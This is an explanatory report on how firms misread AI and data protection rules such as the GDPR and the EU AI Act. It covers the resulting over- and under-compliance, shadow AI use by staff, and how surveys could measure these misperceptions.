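# Misperceived AI rules and their effect on how organisations use AI

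## Rules, beliefs about rules, and AI use at work

Organisations that use artificial intelligence have to follow rules about it, but they act on their understanding of those rules, which can be wrong. A firm may think the law forbids something it allows, or think a use is unrestricted when the law sets conditions on it. Either mistake can change which AI tools the firm buys, what it lets its staff do with them, and what staff do without permission.

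In a hypothetical case, a consultancy wants a tool that listens to online meetings and writes summaries. Its legal team believes that data protection law forbids such tools, so management bans them. The firm's video-call software still saves a transcript of each call, and some staff paste these transcripts into their personal chatbot accounts. Management wanted to protect what people say in meetings, but some of it is now held by a chatbot provider that has no contract with the firm.

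Overcaution may make AI use less safe, but only if several separate things are true. The first is that the lawyers misread the law.

### What the law asks of the firm

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation that handles such data must have a recognised legal ground, tell people what it does with their data, and keep to specific purposes. The United Kingdom kept a closely related version when it left the EU.

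AEPD's *AI voice transcription*, a guidance post from Spain's data protection authority, sets conditions for using software that produces minutes of meetings but does not ban it. A voice generally counts as personal data, so the GDPR applies. Depending on the case, the firm's legal basis can be a contract, consent, or its own legitimate interest, once it has weighed that interest against the speakers' rights. Employees' consent is a weak basis because they may not feel free to refuse. The firm must tell speakers about the transcription beforehand and choose a supplier that is open about how long and where it keeps recordings and whether it trains its models on them. The law firm Covington summarises this guidance and a second document from April 2026 in Inside Privacy's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI‑Based Voice Transcription* (2026), and lists further duties: a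 visible or audible sign throughout the recording, and prompt correction when a transcript attributes words to the wrong person.

So a blanket "forbidden" looks too strict, though it could still be the right answer for a particular product, such as one whose supplier will not explain what happens to the recordings. The guidance also comes from only one national authority, and a court could overrule it.

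The firm also has to consider a second law, the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a short list of practices, sets heavy duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and sets light duties or none for the rest. Most systems fall into this last group, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act also covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots and takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025, since updated).

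The AI Act splits its duties between providers, which develop or market AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The consultancy would be a deployer.

### From the legal text to actual use

How a law affects an employee's use of a chatbot depends on official guidance and legal advice, then on the firm's internal policy (its own rule for its staff, which the law may or may not require), and then on what the employee believes about all of these. The actual requirement is what a rule requires of a given organisation for a given use, as read from its text, official guidance, court rulings and enforcement practice. The perceived requirement is what the people who decide or act believe the rule requires of them. A gap between the two is a misperception. It is an overestimate if they believe the rule is stricter than it is, and an underestimate if they believe it is looser.

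Overcaution can explain the invented case only if the law has an answer that the legal team could get wrong, and sometimes it has none. When informed lawyers disagree about what a rule requires, or cannot say, the law is uncertain and no belief about the rule is plainly mistaken.

Rules and beliefs about rules can be hard to tell apart, and public bodies have disagreed about which is which. *Data sharing myths busted*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the belief that data protection law is a barrier to sharing data "unfounded". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had examined the same complaint under an earlier statute, gathering 87 written responses and attending some 50 meetings. Its *Data Sharing between Public Bodies* (2014) reports that readings of the law varied from person to person and that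 official guidance sometimes conflicted, and it concludes that the form of the law was itself part of the problem. The ICO's view is good evidence but not conclusive, because a regulator has some interest in describing the law it enforces as workable.

Legal advice is an obvious possible source of mistaken beliefs about AI rules. In *Skewing the Results*, Langevoort and Rasmussen reject the caricature of business lawyers as naysayers, but they take seriously the idea that lawyers overstate legal risk out of professional self-interest. A lawyer may have to answer for wrongly approving a tool but will seldom hear again about wrongly blocking one. How often this incentive distorts the advice is an empirical question.

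The misreading also has to be the reason for the ban. If the consultancy would have refused the summariser anyway, because of its price or a client's confidentiality terms, then correcting the lawyers would not change the decision. This link deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the law is such an easy explanation for slow adoption. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the UK's digital regulators, surveyed UK firms and interviewed AI decision-makers. Its report, *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), describes real uncertainty about duties and liability, and a wish for worked examples and templates, but also concludes that much of the delay is organisational.

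Employees act on a version of the policy that may have lost or gained details as it was passed down to them. One might never hear of the ban, another might think it covers the meeting tool but not pasting text, and a third might conclude that all AI is off limits and stop using the spelling checker. The Law Commission recorded an example from health and social care, where an oversight panel described a "culture of anxiety" about sharing data that ran from the boardroom to front-line staff. The panel traced it to instructions that managers had issued to protect their organisations from fines, and thought it kept professionals from cooperating and using their clinical judgement. This account covers most of the chain from law through management instruction and staff belief to behaviour, but it rests on testimony rather than measurement. The panel also reported only that staff held information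 back, not that they sent it through a riskier channel.

Overcaution makes AI use less safe only if people turn to unapproved tools. Shadow IT is the older name for software or devices that people use for work without their employer's approval. Unsanctioned use, or shadow AI, is the use of AI tools in this way, including tools the employer has expressly forbidden. The effect of overcaution on safety therefore depends on the displacement share, the fraction of people who keep using AI through unapproved tools after their employer forbids or withholds an approved one.

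A rough calculation shows when the ban would increase harm. Suppose that without the ban, everyone who wants summaries would use the approved tool, at an expected harm of *a* per person. With the ban, a share *d* of them use unapproved tools, at an expected harm of *u* per person, and the rest give up on summaries. The ban then increases expected harm only if *d* × *u* is greater than *a*. If unapproved tools are three times as risky, more than a third of the would-be users have to switch to them for this to happen; if they are ten times as risky, more than a tenth do. In real firms, some people use personal accounts even when an approved tool is available, so a fair comparison has to subtract them.

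All three quantities are hard to observe. People who break rules rarely want to tell researchers about it, a difficulty that van Rooij and Sokol raise for compliance research in general in *Compliance as the Interaction between Rules and Behavior*. They also see compliance as a two-way process in which rules shape what people do and people's responses shape what the rules come to mean, so the chain can run in both directions. If enough consultancies ban meeting summarisers, for example, the next firm's lawyers may take the bans as evidence of what the law requires.

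### Four reasons for the same ban

Suppose four firms ban the summariser and each tells its staff that the reason is data protection. The four bans look the same to an outsider.

One firm's lawyers mistakenly think the GDPR rules out the tool. They would change their minds if someone they trusted showed them the Spanish guidance.

Another firm has read all the rules and guidance and still cannot tell whether it may use AI in a particular way. It is cautious because a wrong guess might bring a fine. The firm holds no false belief, and its caution may be sensible. DRCF describes something similar among companies that build AI tools for legal work. These companies found that regulators' statements did not make clear where research or referral ends and regulated legal advice begins. The doubt affected how they designed products and, for some start-ups, whether they pursued a product at all. An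 authoritative answer would help such a firm, ideally in the form of a safe harbour, meaning a stated course of conduct that the law treats as sufficient for compliance.

A firm can also know that the law allows the tool and still refuse it, perhaps because its clients discuss redundancies and takeovers in those meetings. That is a policy choice, whether good or bad, and teaching the firm about the GDPR will not change it.

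In the last firm, the head of operations dislikes the tool or does not want to pay for it, and cites "GDPR" because that ends the conversation faster than the real reason would. Digital Health reported that an ICO manager complained of this in the National Health Service, telling a conference that people who wanted to stop a project turned the rules on handling information into a "black art".

What these firms have in common is usually called overcompliance, which means doing more, or refraining from more, than the rule requires, whether by mistake or by choice. For the firm that cannot tell what the rule requires, this label is a guess. The term describes conduct, not beliefs, so the number of overcompliant firms does not show how many have misperceived the rule.

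One useful count of how often a mistake about the rules is the real reason for a decision comes from workplace safety. In 2012 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set up a panel to which anyone could report a decision justified by "health and safety". Dunlop (2014), in *Health and Safety Myth-Busters Challenge Panel*, analysed the first 272 cases. The panel had classed 45% of them as an excuse or poor customer service, 22% as poor communication and 20% as over-interpretation of the rules. It judged 6% to be sensible decisions, and the rest were matters for other regulators. In one case, a hairdresser had refused a customer a drink on health and safety grounds. In another, someone worried that standing on an office chair to hang Jubilee bunting would breach the regulations.

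On these labels, misreading accounts for about a fifth of the cases and excuses for more than twice as many. A government press release, *Dangerous daffodils and 10 more 'elf and safety myths*, went further and called health and safety a "smokescreen", usually for poor customer service. But Dunlop also coded each case for signs of what lay behind it, which gave a less cynical picture. In 86 cases she found evidence that somebody wrongly assumed a regulation existed. The panel had filed 34 of those under over-interpretation and 27 under excuses. Apparently a person can believe in a rule that does not exist and also find it convenient, so a single decision can have more than one of the four reasons behind it.

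The percentages themselves will not apply to AI. The cases came from people who were already suspicious or annoyed enough to write in, and Dunlop warns that they are not a random sample. Many concerned trivial things such as hot drinks and ladders. The panel also had no category for unclear rules, and many AI rules may be unclear.

### Errors in both directions

Overestimating how strict a rule is can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, published guidance for front-line workers who might be afraid that sharing information about a child at risk would break data protection law. Its announcement, *Share information to protect children and young people at risk* (2023), promised that organisations would not get into trouble for such sharing, and cited reviews that had found poor information-sharing in cases where children died or suffered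 serious harm. That finding does not show how much of the problem came from fear of the law and how much from overstretched staff or incompatible computer systems.

Underestimates of what a rule requires get less attention, perhaps because people don't complain about a tool that works. They can lead to undercompliance, or doing less than the rule requires, again by mistake or by choice. This tends to harm people who had no say. Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* describes Otter.ai, a transcription service that can join online meetings and start recording without its user doing anything. The company leaves it to the account holder to get everyone's permission. An employee who doesn't think about permission can therefore have a whole meeting recorded without the others knowing, and the recording sent to servers in the United States.

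A firm that worried only about being too strict would miss uses of AI that may be prohibited. Suppose instead that the consultancy's lawyers had approved the summariser as ordinary office software, and that it also scored how engaged or irritated each speaker sounded. The European Commission lists emotion recognition in the workplace among the practices that the AI Act prohibits, and the AEPD warns that transcription services with emotion detection may fall under such a ban.

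Both errors can occur in the same organisation. While the consultancy's lawyers overestimate the GDPR's restrictions, an employee with a personal chatbot account may assume that data protection is about recordings and that a text file is harmless. Under the AEPD's guidance, however, the GDPR still applies to the content of a conversation, so far as that content relates to a person, even where software has altered the voice beyond recognition.

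## Working out what an AI rule requires

Calling the consultancy's ban a misreading requires comparing it with a better reading of the rule for a particular case. It is usually possible to say what a consultancy in Madrid must do on 5 December 2026 if it buys a certain summariser and uses it for internal meetings, but not whether the AI Act restricts meeting summarisers in general. A usable benchmark therefore has to specify the rule, the organisation's role under it, the use, the date and how firm the answer is.

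How firmly a requirement is established depends mostly on its source. The text of the Act is binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what it means, but a law this new has little case law. The most detailed official reading so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contains more than 130 pages of examples, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and in early December 2026 the draft of 19 May still appeared to be the latest version. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. Secure Privacy also expects regulators to start from the guidelines, which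 seems right, and a firm that departs from them should write down why. But a belief that contradicts an example in a draft is not yet clearly wrong.

### A benchmark needs a date

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has amended the AI Act since 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, it introduced delays because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which made compliance harder than expected. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start only once it had confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, refused and set fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts.

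| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and the AI literacy duty (in a lighter form since 27 July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
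| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A manager who thought in June 2026 that the duties for hiring tools would start in August had read the law in force correctly. By September the same belief overestimated what the law required, because the duties had been postponed. Even the Commission's draft guidelines, which mention the postponement, are out of date on one point. They still say that a high-risk system had to be on the market before 2 August 2026 to escape the new duties, but the Omnibus moved that cut-off to the day the duties begin.

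Firms can easily overestimate or underestimate the AI literacy duty. The original Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission proposed to drop this duty on firms, but Parliament insisted on keeping a softer one. Firms must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty therefore doesn't require every employee to pass a test, though a firm that stopped its training when it read about the Commission's proposal is underestimating it. Cuatrecasas explains the change accurately, but under a heading that still refers to an "obligation to ensure a sufficient AI literacy level", so someone who skims the headings will come away with the old rule.

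### The steps of the AI Act

The Act applies only to AI systems, roughly, machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet with fixed formulas is not one. The Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers in the EU. It also covers firms elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU. It excludes military and national security uses, research before release, and purely personal use. An employee who pastes a client's transcript into a private chatbot account is working, so the exclusion for personal use does not apply. It is less clear whether the employer is the deployer of a tool it has forbidden, because a deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority.

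The next step is to identify the firm's role, because providers carry most of the duties. A firm that buys a tool is normally only a deployer, while one that builds a tool for its own use under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. The European Commission lists three ways a buyer can later become a provider: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

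Some uses are illegal whatever the firm's role. The European Commission's overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work. The bans are narrower than their short names. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so software that infers mood from a written transcript is probably outside the ban. The new ban on generating intimate images applies to a deployer only if it uses a system for that purpose, so a marketing department that makes lawful pictures with a badly safeguarded image generator does not break it.

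One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is through product safety law. A system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body must assess before sale. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

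In a lift, a camera system that stops the doors from closing on someone has a safety function, while a program that groups passengers by floor to shorten the wait does not. But the grouping program would still be a safety component if a crash could set the lift moving with its doors open. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) correctly presents the new definition of a safety component as a narrower test, but a provider still has to work out what happens when its software fails.

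The other route is through Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses within areas such as education, employment, credit, biometrics and law enforcement. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the Commission's view, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the rest of the sales material promotes the high-risk use.

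A system on this list can be exempt under Article 6(3) of the Act if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, detect patterns or deviations in past human decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document why it thinks the exemption applies. However, ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* points out that the exemption is not available for a system that carries out profiling. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

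Transparency duties come last and apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the Omnibus gave extra time only for the marking duty, and only for older systems. A firm would be wrong to think that it postponed transparency duties in general.

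### A tool that ranks CVs

Suppose the consultancy buys a tool that reads job applications, scores the applicants and ranks them for the recruiter. The tool learned to score from past hiring data, so it is an AI system. The vendor is the provider and the consultancy is the deployer. No ban applies as long as the tool reads only CVs, but a version that inferred nervousness from video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition.

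The tool has nothing to do with product safety, so only Annex III matters. The annex covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates, and the Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. A recruiter takes the final decision, but according to Wilson Sonsini, the draft guidelines treat a recruitment system as potentially high-risk even if it only supports a human's judgement.

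A score for suitability evaluates a person from their personal data. That is profiling, so the tool is high-risk and cannot use the exemption for preparatory work, although the vendor might argue that ranking is only preparatory. The draft's exempt examples include a tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, but that tool leaves the judging to the recruiter. This answer is about as firm as one can get without a court ruling. It would be less firm for a tool that sorted applicants by years of experience at the recruiter's request, because it is debatable whether such sorting evaluates them.

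The consultancy has less to do today than it might expect from the label "high-risk". Its main duties under the Act will be to follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep logs and tell applicants about the system. These duties start on 2 December 2027, but they may not apply to the consultancy's system even then. According to Cuatrecasas, if the vendor lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before that date, it can go on selling that model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Two firms could therefore have quite different duties in 2028 while using very similar tools. If a vendor updates its model every few months, someone will have to decide which update changes the design significantly, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

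Discrimination law and the GDPR already apply to hiring. The GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects on people when no human takes part in them. An organisation misreads the rule if it concludes that a high-risk tool is forbidden, or that the tool is unregulated until 2027.

### An internal meeting summariser

The summariser is also an AI system, with the vendor as provider and the consultancy as deployer. No ban applies as long as it does not infer emotions from voices. It is not a safety component, and Annex III does not list writing minutes. If the vendor sells the tool only for writing up meetings, the consultancy therefore has hardly any duties under the AI Act beyond supporting its staff's AI literacy. It does not have to label internal minutes as AI-written, because the disclosure duty for text applies to what a firm publishes to inform the public. Speakers should be told before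 a recording starts, but that requirement comes from data protection law.

That result depends on what the firm does with the summaries. Annex III also covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. If a manager had the tool rate how much each person contributed, the consultancy would have given the tool a high-risk purpose and could take on a provider's duties. Occasionally looking at old minutes before an appraisal presumably would not change the tool's purpose. It is hard to say where the line is, and the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes from one firm to another.

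The problem is harder if the summariser is one feature of a general office assistant. In the draft, the European Commission takes the view that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Read literally, that would make many general-purpose assistants high-risk because somebody could use them to assess job applicants. The draft also excludes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from the intended purpose. Whether screening applicants is a foreseeable use or a foreseeable misuse therefore depends on how carefully the vendor wrote its sales material, which the consultancy cannot control. The guidelines cover only classification, so they will not settle what obligations a firm would have if it used such an assistant only for minutes.

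The vendor must mark generated text, but the Act makes an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. A summary shortens an hour of talk to half a page but is meant to keep the meaning, so informed lawyers could disagree about whether the exception applies. For now, nobody can say whether a vendor's belief about this is right or wrong.

### The belief that the GDPR always requires consent

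The AI Act has very little to do with the summariser, so legal support for a ban would have to come from data protection law. People often support a ban because they believe that the GDPR always requires consent, and that a single objector in the meeting therefore makes the tool unlawful.

This belief is easy to check, because Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for handling personal data and an organisation needs only one:

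- Consent is the basis if the person has freely agreed.
- Contract covers what an organisation needs to do to perform a contract with the person concerned. A client who pays for a recorded consultation could be an example.
- Legal obligation applies where another law demands the processing, as financial rules do for some investment firms' calls.
- Vital interests cover emergencies in which someone's life is at stake.
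- Public task covers work that the law gives to public bodies, such as keeping the minutes of a council meeting.
- Legitimate interests cover an organisation's own reasonable purposes, if it needs the data for them and the affected people's interests do not outweigh its own. Public authorities cannot rely on this basis for their official tasks.

For routine internal meetings, the consultancy would most likely rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It would have to say why it wants summaries, check whether ordinary notes would do, and weigh the intrusion on the speakers. It might pass this test for a weekly planning call but fail it for a disciplinary hearing. The consultancy does not need everyone's agreement in advance, but people can object to processing on this basis, and it must deal with any objection.

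So the belief is false as a general statement about the GDPR, because there is at least one valid alternative to consent. But it can still be true of a particular meeting. Sensitive data, such as health data or trade union membership, needs a further justification on top of the lawful basis, and explicit consent is one option. Other laws can also make consent necessary. German criminal law, for instance, punishes recording someone's private speech without authority, which usually comes from the speaker's consent. A German lawyer who says "we need consent to record this" may therefore be right about the duty even if they attribute it to the wrong statute, and a benchmark that scores their answer as an error is too narrow.

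Insisting on consent can also leave a firm less compliant. Employees' consent is a weak legal basis under the GDPR, so a firm that only collects signatures may have no valid basis for using the tool. The GDPR doesn't require those signatures, and the firm hasn't done the weighing of interests that would have made the tool lawful.

### How often the answer is unclear

The two tools suggest that some cases are clear and others are not, but two examples cannot show how common each kind is. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to measure this by classifying 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions under drafts of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

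In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Even the lowest figure from appliedAI's sample is above that range, which could mean that the Act classifies more applications as high-risk than its drafters expected.

The figures do not support that conclusion, because appliedAI classified a sample of 106 business systems, whereas the Commission's forecast covered applications across the whole economy. A large company may run hundreds of spam filters and translation tools, and the sample may include too few of them.

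The figure also depends on whether unclear cases are counted. It is 18% when all 106 systems are included, but would be 30% if only the systems that appliedAI could classify were counted.

The 40% figure is also based on drafts. The final text may have settled some of the unclear cases and created others, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of systems whose class is unclear today.

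A test of beliefs about AI rules therefore has to include "no clear answer" as a possible answer. A reasonable procedure is to give the same facts to several informed lawyers who do not confer. If they agree, their answer can serve as the benchmark, and people who believe otherwise are probably mistaken. If they disagree, the case belongs in a study of uncertainty. Forcing it into "high-risk" or "not high-risk" would count people as mistaken about a question that has no clear answer. The lawyers' reading of the text may not be enough on its own.

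### When practice is stricter than the text

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security risks of advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints the order with comments by CNAS researchers. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of the models' abilities in cyberattack and defence would determine which ones the framework covers. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

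Going by the text alone, a developer that believed it needed the government's permission to release a model was overestimating what the order required. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The administration then reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto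 Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, bases its argument mainly on these events. Its author, Adam Conner, made the same charge in October on the legal site Lawfare. The headline of Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system".

The Center for American Progress is left-leaning and critical of the administration, so its wording needs some checking. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a late June post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order as a de facto preapproval regime, and its author had argued as much when Trump signed the order. The description is more credible because the two groups agree on it.

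The Center for American Progress also argues, less convincingly, that the government was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic about seven weeks before the framework was due, and under a separate legal power, so it cannot have been punishing Anthropic for breaking the framework's terms. The action did show every other developer that the government could take a released model away from the public. That could explain OpenAI's restraint two weeks later, but so could a wish to stay on good terms with a large customer.

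A developer's lawyer who advised in July 2026 that "we should not release this model until the government agrees" was therefore giving stricter advice than the order's text supports. The advice was probably still accurate, because the actual requirement depends on how the order is enforced as well as how it is worded. Survey designers who scored the lawyer against the text alone would have recorded an overestimate and recommended training, even though the lawyer understood the situation better than they did.

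Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter from June describes the same events differently, as case-by-case interventions without clear rules that created major uncertainty for the industry. If that is right, developers faced something closer to legal uncertainty than to a hidden licence requirement, because nobody outside the government could say what would earn approval. Both readings lead to the same caution before a release, but a developer facing a settled practice of approval can at least apply and wait, while one facing case-by-case intervention would first need the government to publish the rules.

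Either way, the practice applies only to the few companies that build the most capable models. An American accountancy firm that refused to use a chatbot because "the government now licenses AI" would have heard about a real practice and wrongly assumed that it covered the firm.

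## Measuring what organisations believe the rules say

A researcher can look for misperception by asking people in organisations what they think a rule requires and comparing their answers with a benchmark for what it does require. Few surveys about AI rules do this. Most pollsters ask whether a firm has heard of the AI Act, feels familiar with it or feels ready for it, and the answers are easy to mistake for evidence about misperception.

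### What readiness polls leave out

The software company Conga commissioned a poll of 1,501 decision-makers in sales, revenue and legal teams. IT Brief UK reports that 89% of British business leaders thought their organisations were ready for the AI Act, compared with 82% in Germany and 68% in France. Britain had the highest figure but is outside the EU, so the Act covers fewer firms there. British leaders may have prepared more thoroughly, or many may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had little to prepare for. The poll cannot separate these explanations because nobody asked the leaders what they thought the Act required of their organisations.

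Deloitte's *AI Act Survey* is similarly hard to interpret. Among German companies, 35.7% felt well prepared but only 26.2% had begun to address the Act. The gap could reflect overconfidence, but a company whose only AI is a spam filter would be right to feel prepared without having done anything.

Awareness is no better as a measure. According to Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act*, a poll of 602 companies for the German digital association Bitkom found that 24% were not aware of the Act, but some of those that were aware may still misunderstand it, for example by thinking it bans chatbots. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, from KVK, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, describes many entrepreneurs who wonder whether the Act applies to them, which is uncertainty rather than a mistaken belief. In Ireland, the law firm Arthur Cox found that 25%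 of companies were unclear about their obligations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025). Those companies may be the better informed ones, since anyone who has read the Act closely will be unclear about parts of it, and some of the other 75% may be sure of an interpretation that is wrong.

Mondaq's *AI Survey 2025* comes closer to measuring mistaken beliefs, because it compares what firms expect with what they plan to do. Of its respondents, 28% said they would develop AI tools in-house, but only 14% expected the Act to affect them heavily. The article infers that many underestimate the Act, since developers have the most duties under it. But a firm that builds its own meeting summariser is a provider with very few duties. If half of the in-house developers build only tools like that, 14% is about the share of respondents who should expect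 a heavy effect.

Asking people to rate their own knowledge does not show what they believe the rules say. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey of 15 people about turning legal duties into software requirements, a third described their knowledge of the AI Act as "basic". People could choose that word whether they had read one newsletter or all the annexes.

### Questions with a known answer

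A better method is to describe a concrete case, ask what the law requires, and compare the reply with the benchmark. Each wrong answer then counts as an overestimate or an underestimate. An invented questionnaire for the consultancy in Madrid, with answers as of December 2026, could look like this:

| Question | Too strict (+1) | Correct (0) | Too loose (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May we use a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs? | No, the AI Act bans it | Yes, but it is high-risk, with duties for new models from December 2027 | Yes, it is ordinary office software |
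| Does the GDPR require every speaker's consent to an AI summary of a routine meeting? | Yes, always | No, but we need another legal basis and must tell the speakers | No, internal meetings fall outside the GDPR |
| What must we do about our staff's AI skills? | Make everyone pass a test | Take measures to support AI literacy | Nothing |
| May we use software that infers from employees' voices whether they are bored? | No, and we may not transcribe their voices either | No | Yes, if they know about it |

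Suppose that four people answer it:

| Respondent | CVs | Consent | AI skills | Boredom | Overestimates | Underestimates | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Sales manager | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| IT manager | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HR manager | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The firm's average score is zero, the same as if all four people had answered everything correctly, but half of the 16 answers are wrong. The IT manager also scores zero, with two mistakes out of four. Reporting "50% correct" would show that there is a problem but not what to do about it. Telling everyone that the rules are less strict than they think would help the lawyer but make the sales manager's mistakes worse. It is more useful to report that 25% of answers were too strict and 25% too loose, broken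 down by question and by job. The breakdown by job matters because the lawyer's mistakes determine which tools the firm bans, while the sales manager's determine what happens to client transcripts.

Each question has three substantive answers because a yes-or-no question can detect errors in only one direction. If the law allows a tool, every wrong answer overestimates how strict the law is, and the reverse is true if the law bans it. A questionnaire that asked only about permitted tools would therefore make any workforce look overcautious.

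When people guess on a survey, their wrong answers look like false beliefs. Suppose 60% of staff know that a tool is legal and the other 40% don't know either way. If everyone has to answer yes or no, about half of those guessing will say it is illegal, so about 20% of all staff will appear to think the law is stricter than it is. Offering a "not sure" option removes most of this error, and asking people how confident they are removes some of the rest. Researchers should report "not sure" answers separately instead of counting them as wrong.

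Researchers also have to ask about the law and the employer's policy in separate questions. An employee who says "we're not allowed to use chatbots" may be describing the policy accurately and have no view about the law. In an online survey, some respondents will put the questions to a chatbot, so the survey will partly measure the chatbot's answers. This may not distort the results much if those respondents would also ask a chatbot at work, but researchers should ask whether they used one for the survey.

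### What people know about other laws

Researchers were testing people's knowledge of the law long before AI rules existed. *Do People Know the Law?* (Van Rooij, 2021) reviews this work, covering laypeople and professionals in employment, family affairs, criminal justice, education and health care. Ignorance and misunderstanding were common in all these fields, although knowledge varied with the law, the people and the country. AI rules are newer and change more often, so they are probably misunderstood too.

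Van Rooij also found evidence that people tend to equate their own norms with the law. An employee who finds recording colleagues creepy would then tend to think it illegal, and one who finds it harmless to think it legal. If that happens with AI, some people in an office will think the rules are stricter than they are, others will think they are looser, and their opinions about AI will predict which mistake they make. A survey can check this by also asking what respondents think the law should be.

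For data protection law, the ICO's *Data Controller Study* (2024) has the widest coverage of organisations, but it did not test their knowledge of the law. The survey covered 2,280 UK organisations in October and November 2023. Of these, 64% felt very or fairly familiar with data protection law. The challenges they named included a lack of expertise in understanding the legal requirements (38%) and a lack of clarity about those requirements (35%). But 73% said the law placed little or no constraint on their core activities.

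These figures mostly describe very small organisations, since 74% of the sample were sole traders. Among organisations with more than 250 employees, 93% felt familiar with the law, but 71% also felt constrained by it to at least some extent, though the ICO warns that some of these subgroups are tiny. Large organisations handle more personal data, so the law may really constrain them more, or their legal departments may read it too strictly. Telling these explanations apart would require questions that have a right answer. Even answers to simple factual questions were unreliable. For example, some sole traders reported that between two and nine employees were responsible for their data protection compliance.

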